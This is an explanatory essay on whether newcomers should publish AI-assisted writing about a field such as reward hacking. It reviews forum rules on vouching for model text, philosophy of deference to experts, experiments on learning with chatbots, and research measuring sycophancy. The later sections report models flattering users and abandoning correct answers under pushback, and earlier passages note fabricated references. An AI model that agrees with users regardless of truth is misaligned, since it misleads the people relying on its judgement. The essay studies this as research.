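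The rule is hardest on people who think well but write badly, like the five careful authors in the invented example above whose unaided drafts read poorly. TsviBT maintains that anyone who has thoroughly investigated a model's surprising claims can write something better than the model did. A commenter called this false, since making text readable is a separate skill. TsviBT would welcome the clumsy version, because a reader can often work out what a struggling writer meant. But a scientist writing in a second language told Mills that journals won't accept broken English, and that it makes an author seem stupid. According to the scientist, almost all non-native speakers applying for doctoral positions now write in the same model-generated officialese, so readers no longer judge them by it.

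Polishing can also damage good ideas. In a comment on TsviBT's essay, a doctoral student complained that a supervisor kept running the student's rough mathematical notes through a model. The results looked more like a publication, but the student found the ideas garbled.

Writing every sentence by hand doesn't protect authors from a model's factual mistakes. Mills encourages people to ask Claude for sources and fact-checks, as long as they treat the sources like those of an eager intern on the first day and expect to discard most of them. An author who writes every sentence but skips the checking can sincerely testify to something false. One commenter on LessWrong's 2026 rules cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had written the words. Others in the discussion cited a featured LessWrong post on solar storms whose author had used models in the research.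 A reader showed it to an expert, who judged the plasma physics "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it probably contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought that its main claim stood and that most complaints about the use of models missed the point.

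## The case for publishing only what you can check

People who think writers should publish only what they can check would object to errors like those in the solar storms post even if the author had written every sentence by hand. They would accept a model-drafted paragraph if the author had good grounds for every claim in it.

### Rules that ask writers to vouch

LessWrong adopted a rule of this kind in March 2025. Established users could publish text a model had helped write if they added significant value, spent at least one minute on every 50 words and vouched for all of it. They had to leave out any information they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand. First-time posters could not use model text.

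The essayist Gwern had proposed something similar in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. Anyone who posts a model's answer should first improve it and check that its references exist and support what the answer attributes to them. Gwern also thinks that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Readers have chatbots of their own, so an unchecked answer gives them nothing they couldn't have got themselves. Both policies exempt text that the author labels as a model's output, since the author isn't vouching for it.

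The Swift forum moderator who compared bluffing to lying warns, in *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, that models "launder misinformation", because writers hesitate less over a model's unfounded claims than over their own. A newcomer who writes that an imperfect reward always makes a system worse might stop at "always" and wonder how they know, but they may not question the word if a model added it while tidying their sentence. The moderator wants people to review everything a model writes for them, especially claims they might not fully understand. That reviewing will probably take as much time as the model saves, but the moderator thinks a model might still help people write posts they couldn't have written before.

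### Sixteen minutes with the explainer

Reading the 800-word explainer twice at 240 words a minute takes nearly seven of the 16 minutes that LessWrong's rule sets for it. If the draft makes 30 factual claims, the remaining time allows less than 20 seconds for each. A newcomer who spends two minutes searching for the warehouse-robot paper and five on the abstract by Skalse and colleagues has about two minutes left for everything else. Those two checks might be enough to remove the fabricated reference and correct "always", but only if the newcomer happens to choose those claims.

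The time limit is only a minimum, and a conscientious newcomer would keep going until they had verified the rest. But a rule against including what you don't understand is hard to follow, because people often think they understand things when they don't. One commenter on the policy suggested that an author could satisfy it by carefully reading Claude's rewrite of their text and confirming that Claude hadn't made up anything they weren't sure about. The explainer could pass that check with the misused term uncorrected and Turner's objection still missing.

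### The argument and the textbook objection

The reasoning behind these rules runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone who publishes a claim as their own vouches for it.
2. Nobody should vouch for a claim they can't check.
3. Newcomers often can't check what a model tells them about a field.
4. So newcomers should not publish such claims as their own.

*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) supports the first premise as it applies to research. It argues that people who hand part of their research to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, although they may sometimes share that responsibility with the AI's designers.

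The second premise looks too strong, because newcomers can't check textbooks either. A newcomer who describes DeepMind's block-flipping arm hasn't seen the experiment, and one who cites a theorem may not be able to follow its proof. If it's acceptable to rely on a textbook for these things, it isn't clear why it would be wrong to rely on a model.

The philosopher Hardwig defended this kind of reliance on others in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct without having the evidence for either, and doubted ever being able to follow the mathematics of relativity. According to Hardwig, a layperson can have good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if they couldn't carry out the expert's inquiry or understand the evidence. Otherwise, people's beliefs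 would become less rational as their society learned more.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured some 300,000 events to find the 47 it was looking for. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. Hardwig points out that most footnotes citing other work are also appeals to authority.

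If Hardwig is right, the second premise needs to change, because a writer can vouch for a claim either after checking it or with good reason to believe that someone else has the evidence. Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to other people's evidence is sound only if it ends with a person who has that evidence. For the robot arm, the chain runs from the newcomer through a textbook to the researchers who ran the experiment. A claim from an assistant may also lead back to those researchers, through the assistant's training text or a page it found. But the chain may end at the assistant, as it does for the warehouse-robot study, and the newcomer can't tell from the sentence where it ends.

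Defenders of models can also cite Hardwig, who thought that even a lesser expert's opinion was better than a layperson's, and that laypeople should usually defer to experts instead of making up their own minds. If a model knows more about reward hacking than a newcomer does, the newcomer should apparently believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and that something can be both an instrument and an expert. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating models as if they were people giving testimony, without assuming that they have intentions, to work out when to rely on them. A newcomer can then assess a model with the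 same questions a sensible layperson would ask of an expert.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had made laypeople's trust in experts look blind, and set out to find evidence laypeople could use. Goldman imagined a novice who hears two apparent experts disagree and doesn't know enough to settle the matter. The novice might consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

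Novices can sometimes follow an argument well enough to see that it works, whether a person or a model supplies it. Once told that flipping a block raises its bottom face, a newcomer can see why DeepMind's reward failed. But most expert arguments depend on what Goldman calls "esoteric" statements, whose truth a novice can't judge. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes instead. If one expert rebuts all her rival's points and he can't rebut any of hers, she probably knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them.

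Smoothness is even weaker evidence when the writing comes from a model, and staging a debate doesn't help much. A newcomer who asks an assistant to defend Turner's view and then attack it may well get a confident case both times. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, add that a model's account of its reasoning can be a plausible explanation for an answer that was already settled. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can show when a human is struggling. This is too strong for chat assistants, which often express doubt, but a novice can't easily tell whether they express it about the claims that are wrong.

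Agreement among experts seems more promising. Goldman shows mathematically that it counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and the novice learns that expert Y believes it too. Y's agreement adds support only if this ratio is greater than 1:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

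If expert Y would follow expert X whether or not a claim was true, the likelihood ratio of Y's endorsement, given X's, is exactly 1, so it adds no evidence. For example, if a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, X's endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80 per cent. Y's endorsement then raises it to 94 per cent if Y judges independently, but leaves it at 80 per cent if Y copies X.

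Assistants from different companies are not fully independent, because they learn from overlapping text. Marchal and colleagues warn that widespread reliance on such systems could make people's knowledge more uniform. But the assistants don't all make the same mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked three of them about a dissertation, each gave a different wrong title, so comparing the answers would have shown that at least two were wrong. Assistants are more likely to share a mistake that is common in writing, such as the idea that trained systems want reward. Agreement between them is therefore some evidence that an obscure reference is real, but weaker evidence that a popular belief is correct.

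Novices can also consult people who are qualified to judge experts, often indirectly through degrees and other credentials. Specialists do evaluate models. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models did about as well as specialists on multiple-choice questions about research into microbes that cause cancer. They also found most of the key points that three experts had collectively identified. This is good evidence about appraising papers in that field, but a newcomer writing about reward hacking needs evidence about reward hacking. For the most consequential topics, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that no credible, independent infrastructure exists for finding out how well AI performs, and that companies can't credibly grade their own work. (The paper proposes a method of evaluation itself, so it has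 some interest in finding the present ones inadequate.)

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest because they work without social or economic pressures. But the companies that build assistants want people to keep using them, and training can reward agreement with the user. Unlike a biased human expert, who usually favours a sponsor or a school of thought, a sycophantic assistant favours whatever the newcomer already thinks. Newcomers should therefore be most suspicious of an assistant when it agrees with them.

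Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A novice in the year 2000 can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert. A newcomer can test an assistant in a similar way, for instance by looking up 20 references it has supplied. If all 20 exist and support the claims attached to them, the newcomer has reason to trust the assistant's references on that topic. But the newcomer has learned little about whether the assistant can identify the objections specialists take seriously, which is harder to check by looking things up.

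Lange proposes deferring to an AI system with a proven record unless the question falls outside the area where people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system probably didn't consider. A newcomer can act on a disagreement, for instance by trusting the paper by Skalse and colleagues over an assistant's summary of it. It is harder to tell whether a question falls within an area where an assistant has proved reliable, because a general-purpose assistant will answer questions about almost anything.

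The philosopher Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that Goldman's tests give novices what they need, even when the experts are human. Climate contrarians, for example, dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink. To judge that accusation, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another, which takes expertise. Levy thinks people do use the tests, but only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), Levy's reply to critics, clarifies that people can still gain knowledge from experts this way.

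If Levy is right, a lot depends on where a newcomer starts. Someone who begins with a good textbook can extend their trust to the papers it cites, and use a model to help find and explain them. But a newcomer who starts with a crank's blog may come to trust other cranks, and a model that repeats the mainstream view could help them.

### Relying on a textbook and relying on a model

The textbook objection defeats a rule that writers must personally verify everything they publish, because that would exclude most footnotes. But newcomers usually have better reasons to trust a textbook than an assistant's answer. Marchal and colleagues note that peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty support the credibility of human experts. A textbook has named authors whose reputations suffer if it is wrong, and thousands of readers may have had a chance to report its mistakes. An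 assistant usually writes an answer for one person, so the newcomer may be the only one who ever checks it.

This difference is a matter of degree. Newcomers also learn from anonymous blog posts, which have few of these safeguards, and an assistant may well be more accurate than many of them. For private study, a newcomer could reasonably believe an assistant on many points. Publishing its claims without saying where they came from is harder to defend, because readers will apply Goldman's questions to the newcomer's credentials and track record when the claim depends on the assistant's.

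A newcomer can often replace a claim they can't verify with a narrower one they can. For example, they may be unable to verify an assistant's statement that Turner's objection is the most important one, but they can read Turner's essay and write that Turner disputed the idea in 2022. This takes longer than accepting the assistant's statement, and it doesn't tell readers how much weight specialists give the objection, but readers can check it against the essay.

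## Do newcomers learn more or less with a model's help?

A newcomer who opens Turner's essay to confirm one sentence will probably learn something that an assistant's one-line verdict would not have taught them. Defenders of models expect newcomers to learn more with a model's help because they can get quick answers to their questions. People who want writers to compose every sentence themselves expect newcomers to learn less, because the model removes the struggle they would have learned from. Researchers have tested both predictions, and the results depend heavily on what the model did and what the researchers measured.

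The experiments on press releases and customer support mostly measured the quality of people's work while they could use a model. A newcomer also needs knowledge they can use without the model, for instance to answer a reader's question about the explainer or to notice that the assistant's next answer is wrong.

### A chatbot in place of a search engine

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group researched the subject with Google and the other with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote the advice.

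Across the experiments, people who learned from a model's summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice, which was shorter and less original. When 1,501 other people rated such advice without knowing its source, they found it less helpful and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, according to infoDOCKET (2025). They were also less willing to follow it.

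To test whether ChatGPT had simply given people less information, Melumad and Yun showed 1,979 people the same material either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, they compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, so that both groups used the same company's product. The differences remained, which suggests that a ready-made summary changes how people learn even when it leaves nothing out.

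These measures are not quite a test of knowledge. People may write short advice because they know little or because they don't care, and the participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was. People who read similar summaries will also tend to write similar things, even if they all understood the subject. The experiments are convincing evidence that people did less with what they had read, but weaker evidence that they knew less.

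In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) measured learning by counting arguments. They gave each of 194 adults one of four debated claims, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and asked for arguments on both sides. The participants then researched the claim with either a search engine or a chatbot running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Afterwards they listed arguments again and explained their own opinion.

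Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58. Chatbot users' explanations averaged 2.82 for reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4, and search users' averaged 2.85. Neither difference was close to statistical significance. The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could easily have missed a small one. Most adults have already heard the arguments about school uniforms, which left them little to learn. Any argument missing from a person's first list counted as new, so people may have already known some of the "new" arguments.

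The chatbot users spent eight minutes on their research, compared with five and a half for the search users. Melumad and Yun's participants, by contrast, spent less time when they learned from a model. Chatbots may therefore reduce learning mainly when people use them to finish sooner, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. The longer research time is also a weak argument for chatbots, since their users took about 45% longer to learn roughly the same amount.

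An experiment at Bentley University in the United States is closer to the reward-hacking explainer. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to write an essay on how the internet or the power grid works. The students had ten minutes to learn about the topic with ChatGPT or Google, then wrote the essay again. They then repeated the exercise with the other topic and the other tool. Two science teachers graded all 80 essays for seven qualities, including accuracy, depth and organisation, without knowing which tool the writer had used.

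The essays improved about equally with ChatGPT and Google. They became more accurate, deeper and broader, and the teachers saw more expertise in them. The tools differed significantly on only one of the seven qualities, accuracy, which averaged 4.08 out of 5 after ChatGPT and 3.60 after Google. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about hallucinations, but it may be luck, because an overall test across all seven qualities found no significant difference.

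Students could also keep notes and consult them while writing, so the essays measure what they could put together from notes, not what they would remember later. Most students did not copy their notes outright, but one asked ChatGPT to combine everything it had explained into "one flowing, cohesive essay", a single request that can turn explanations into a finished draft.

### When the model does the task

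Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what happens when people can have AI do the work for them. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used the programming language Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The others used documentation and web search, according to The Decoder. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts behind the tasks, without using AI.

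The engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study. If the assistant had no effect on learning, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about once in a hundred such experiments. The assistant saved only about two minutes, which was not a statistically significant difference, partly because some engineers spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to it. (Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in finding this.)

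The gap was widest on questions about why code fails, which people need to understand to check an assistant's work. The engineers without the assistant made more mistakes during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that those engineers learned by fixing them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
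|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

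The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the engineers with no assistant. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent. A newcomer who asks what a proxy is and then writes the paragraph resembles the people in the last row, while one who pastes in a paragraph the model wrote resembles those in the first.

These results don't establish that asking the right questions protects anyone from learning less. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the score of 86 per cent comes from only two people. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that the way people used the assistant caused the difference.

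Essay writing looks more relevant to newcomers than programming does. The best-known experiment on it is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which divided 54 people into three groups of 18 to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity over three sessions. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at different electrodes is linked. They were also the worst at quoting from their own essays and felt the least ownership of them.

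Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, the effects persisted when participants who had used ChatGPT wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced mental engagement "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings and did not clearly explain how they corrected for running so many. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even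 if there were no real differences.

Weaker connectivity is hard to interpret because, as Stanković and colleagues point out, it may reflect a different strategy, a shift in attention or less motivation. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without help.

The quoting test is easier to understand, but it measures little that matters to a newcomer. People naturally struggle to repeat a sentence they didn't compose, whether or not they understood it. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report the results. The search-engine group could quote their essays about as well as the people who had no help, so outside help alone didn't harm recall, though having ChatGPT produce the words may have. The paper reports the fourth session's quoting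 results in opposite directions in two places.

A model can also take over a smaller job, such as keeping notes. In Momeni and Hoeber (2026), *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, 36 computer science students researched security problems in internet routing, a topic none of them had studied. They worked in two sessions a week apart and saved sources they found themselves. Half wrote their own notes. For the other half, GPT-4o mini summarized the saved sources, and the students could check the summaries against the sources and correct them. At the end, everyone wrote up what they had learned.

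The students with AI summaries covered more concepts, while those who had taken notes made more connections between concepts. In the second session, the AI group took 55 seconds to get back into the topic, compared with 95 for the note-takers. An explainer on reward hacking needs both coverage and connections. Covering more concepts makes it more likely to include Turner's objection, and connecting them lets the newcomer explain how the objection relates to the robot arm.

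But the students could still see their saved material, including the summaries, while they wrote. They may have taken some of the extra concepts straight from it, so the experiment measured performance with the tool at least as much as knowledge. The summaries also took work to use. In the second session alone, each student corrected about two claims that had no basis in the cited source.

### When the model acts as a tutor

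A tutor is supposed to leave the learner better able to work alone, so an AI tutor ought to teach more than a tool for finishing tasks. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared two GPT-4 assistants among nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give students the answer, while the other followed instructions to guide them with hints that teachers had helped to write.

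During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot earned grades 48 per cent higher than students with no AI, and students with the hint-giving version earned grades 127 per cent higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints largely prevented this loss but did not produce a clear gain on the exam. Divekar and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a "crutch" that affected the students' skill once it was gone.

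Three trials from 2026 in ordinary classes reached different results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported on a trial in which teachers led their classes in using a Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. The strongest students gained most, whereas in the customer-support study the least skilled gained most. Google makes the tutor, so the result would be more convincing if outsiders replicated it.

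Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students made small gains, about the same size as those from Khan Academy alone. They seldom used the tutor, so the trial shows little about how well it teaches. It suggests that people who can ask for help at any time may not do so.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues report a trial with 30 instructors at a US university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

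In Sierra Leone, teachers directed how their classes used the tutor, which may be one reason for the better result. The trials also differed in country, age group, subject and software, so comparing them can't show whether the teachers' direction improved the result. This matters for newcomers because most have no teacher to decide when they should ask for an answer and when they should keep trying.

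Reviews that combine many studies are more favourable to models. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on how to use language models well, cites four large reviews from 2025 that generally found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids that used language models, with 955 students in all. Students with the aids scored an average of 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge, though results can vary widely around such averages.

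The reviewers also estimated that the result of another such trial would probably fall between a loss of 0.81 standard deviations and a gain of 1.88. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The average benefit may be real, but it gives a newcomer little idea of what to expect from a particular assistant used in a particular way.

### Why better work can leave less knowledge

Cognitive load theory, which Delikoura and colleagues use to interpret research on students and language models, separates useful effort from wasted effort. People waste effort on badly presented material, but the effort of connecting new ideas with what they already know builds lasting knowledge. A model can reduce both kinds. If it explains Skalse and colleagues' definition in everyday words, it spares a newcomer the effort of decoding notation. But if it also works out how the definition applies to the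 robot arm, it does the work that would have helped the newcomer remember the definition.

Momeni and Hoeber connect this with older research on memory, in which people remembered material better after retrieving it themselves, and learned more from organising it than from having it organised for them. They also use a scale of engagement that predicts more learning as people do more with the material. Reading a summary is passive, correcting it takes more thought, and writing one's own notes means producing something new. The scores in Shen and Tamkin's table follow a similar pattern, with people who handed over the coding doing badly and people who asked for explanations doing well.

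Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that effort matters. *PAUSE* describes a study of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could answer, and this had a lasting negative effect on their performance in later supervised tests. Other changes over those years may have contributed, since the study was not an experiment. But it covers far more people and a much longer period than the experiments.

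Another explanation is that people who use a chatbot see fewer sources. "Traditional search forces you to pose queries, compare sources and synthesize," Yun told NMSU, the university where he teaches. Students at Bentley visited an average of between five and six websites in ten minutes of searching. A newcomer who searches for "reward hacking" and opens that many pages will probably find two that use the term in different senses. A chatbot's summary may include only one sense, which gives the newcomer no reason to suspect there is another.

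In Melumad and Yun's experiment with identical material, people learned less from the summary even when it contained the same facts, which suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the difference. People may learn more when they compare and combine information themselves, and they can still do this while using a model. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a mixed approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem and suggest search terms, then confirm the facts and sources with a search engine.

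A chatbot can also help newcomers learn by explaining something again at a different level, which textbooks and websites can't do. In the Bentley experiment, students told ChatGPT to simplify or expand its explanations, and their requests were about twice as long as their Google searches. Divekar and colleagues relate these adjustments to the old idea in education that people learn best from material slightly beyond what they could manage alone. They also think that writing such requests makes students identify what they don't understand.

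If so, this didn't lead to better essays. Divekar and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT moved the students' effort from combining sources to describing gaps in their knowledge, and left total learning about the same. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Feeling engaged isn't a reliable sign of learning either. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional study methods.

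These mechanisms explain how a newcomer can perform better with a model's help but learn less. In an invented example, explaining reward hacking takes ten steps. A newcomer working alone gets six right and can still reproduce five a week later. When a model supplies most of the steps, the newcomer's draft gets nine right, but a week later they can reproduce only three. Because the newcomer sees only the improved draft, they may well overestimate how much they have learned.

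Good performance does not have to come at the expense of learning, though. Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor, which left more of the thinking to students, raised practice grades far more than the ordinary chatbot did, and its users did not do worse on the exam, as the chatbot's users did. The less educated Argentines who used an assistant to answer the imaginary boss also gained knowledge, although their knowledge rose much less than their performance. In an experiment cited by Shen and Tamkin, AI improved people's Facebook posts and performance reviews, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks that they did alone.

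### Which experiments resemble writing an article

The two small experiments where students wrote about unfamiliar technical topics come closest to a newcomer's situation. Divekar and colleagues' students learned about a subject and then explained it in prose, and experienced teachers judged whether the explanations were correct. Momeni and Hoeber's students found their own sources and returned to them a week later, much as someone preparing an article does. Neither experiment found that AI clearly helped or harmed learning overall. But with only 20 and 36 participants, they could have missed any effect that wasn't large, and both let participants consult their notes or saved material while writing.

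Like newcomers writing about a field, Shen and Tamkin's engineers had to produce something that depended on concepts they had only just met, with an assistant that could do the whole job. Several handed over all the coding even though they knew a quiz was coming. Newcomers who are writing expect no quiz, so they have even less reason to do the work themselves.

When a programmer misunderstands Trio, the program often fails, and Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned by dealing with such failures. An explainer that misuses "reward hacking" produces no error message, so newcomers who write one without a model may struggle less, and learn less from the struggle, than the programmers did. In that case, they would lose the model's explanations without gaining the feedback that made working alone worthwhile for the programmers. Criticism from a model could in principle supply some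 of that feedback, if it is any good.

The other experiments are less like writing about an unfamiliar field. Melumad and Yun's participants wrote practical advice for an imaginary friend, and Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's researched debates that most people already knew. Kosmyna and colleagues studied people writing essays, but measured their brain activity and memory for wording, not what they learned about a subject. The school trials used set exercises with correct answers, in courses someone else had planned. They are useful evidence on whether hints teach better than answers, but newcomers have to choose their own questions. Anand and Idan found that the students who knew least gained no clear advantage from choosing their own questions with ChatGPT.

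Motivation differs too. Shen and Tamkin told their engineers to work as quickly as possible, which would have encouraged them to delegate to the model. Newcomers who write about AI safety because it interests them may be more willing to read an explanation twice, but many of them use a model because they have a job and little free time.

Most of these experiments also tested people within an hour of using the model. Someone who reads about a field for several weeks meets the same ideas repeatedly, and might learn what they missed by delegating one paragraph. Or they might delegate every paragraph, and the losses could add up. No experiment described here followed people through weeks of writing about a new field and then tested them without help.

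The assistants in these studies ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and gpt-5-mini. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can probably explain things better, which should help people who ask for explanations. But GPT-4o could already write the full solution to both tasks in Shen and Tamkin's study, so the loss they measured didn't arise because the model was bad at programming. A stronger model would have left the engineers who delegated everything with just as little to do.

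## Does a model correct a newcomer's argument or agree with it?

A model's criticism can point out a newcomer's mistakes, as error messages do for a programmer, but only if the criticism depends on the draft's faults. When a model is sycophantic, its criticism depends partly on what the newcomer seems to believe.

### How training on approval produces agreement

Models learn to write explainers and arguments mostly from people's ratings, or "what gets people to click thumbs up", as Mills put it in *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* (LessWrong, July 2025). *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of this kind of training, points out that a model can seem more helpful just by assuming the user is right.

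Raters may not notice that they are rewarding agreement. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a study in *Science* in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more likely to come back for others. They often called the models "objective" or "fair", even when the models had only echoed their views.

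Mills adds that pre-training makes models very good at inferring things about an author from small clues in the wording. A model can therefore infer what a particular user would like to read, so its answers may not be biased in one consistent direction that a newcomer could learn to correct for. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark on which models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48 per cent of cases.

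### What a flip rate counts

One way to measure sycophancy is to ask a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X". *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* explains that questions the model gets wrong both times cancel out, so the difference between the two error rates shows the effect of the user's belief.

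Other tests start from the model's own answer. The user pushes back, and the flip rate is the share of answers the model then abandons. A low flip rate isn't always good, because a model that never changes its answer never corrects a mistake. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) therefore measures two rates on multiple-choice questions. When a user suggested a wrong option, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, gave up 47.6 per cent of its right answers. When its answer was wrong and the user suggested the right option, it switched 99.8 per cent of the time. The figures for GPT-4o were 8.3 and 79.9 per cent. A small model called SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, so its agreement was no evidence that a suggestion was right.

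Huang and Zhang (2026) show in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* how much else a single flip rate leaves out. They ran about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 commercial models. Each exchange contained a question, an answer and one line of pushback, followed by a request to answer again. They also ran every exchange without the pushback, because models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again. The effect of the pushback is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

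On 240 moral questions, how often models changed their answers depended heavily on whether the user stated the opposite opinion or merely challenged the answer. GPT-5 mini flipped 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13.1 points after the opinion and 21.7 after the challenge. The rankings of ten of the models under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. A newcomer who reads that an assistant resists pushback would therefore need to know which kind was tested.

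The effect of an opposing opinion also varied by question, which an average hides. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral question 21 times to find the questions it answered inconsistently. On those, the effect was about 40 points larger than on questions the model always answered the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points overall but by 91.7 on the ten questions where it wavered most. Claude Opus 5 did not move on either kind. If the same pattern holds outside ethics, models will be most easily swayed on questions that specialists still argue about, such as whether trained systems seek reward.

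A model that changes its answer after pushback may also be rechecking its work rather than giving in. On arithmetic problems, pushback often made Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through the sum again. It showed its working in 15 per cent of replies without pushback and in at least 70 per cent under most kinds of pushback, and the large majority of the reworked answers were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched sides without showing its working, and when presented with an opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. If measured only by how often they changed their answers, both models would appear to give in. Nine of the 11 models ran without the extra reasoning that many assistants now do before they reply, which might have changed the results.

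### Pressure over many turns

People who care about an argument usually make it more than once. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of up to 25 turns with another language model, which played a user who is sure of something false, never concedes and produces a new argument each time. The tested model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice, so partial concessions did not count.

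| Model | Collapsed on false facts within 5 turns | Collapsed on false facts within 25 turns | Endorsed a stereotype within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
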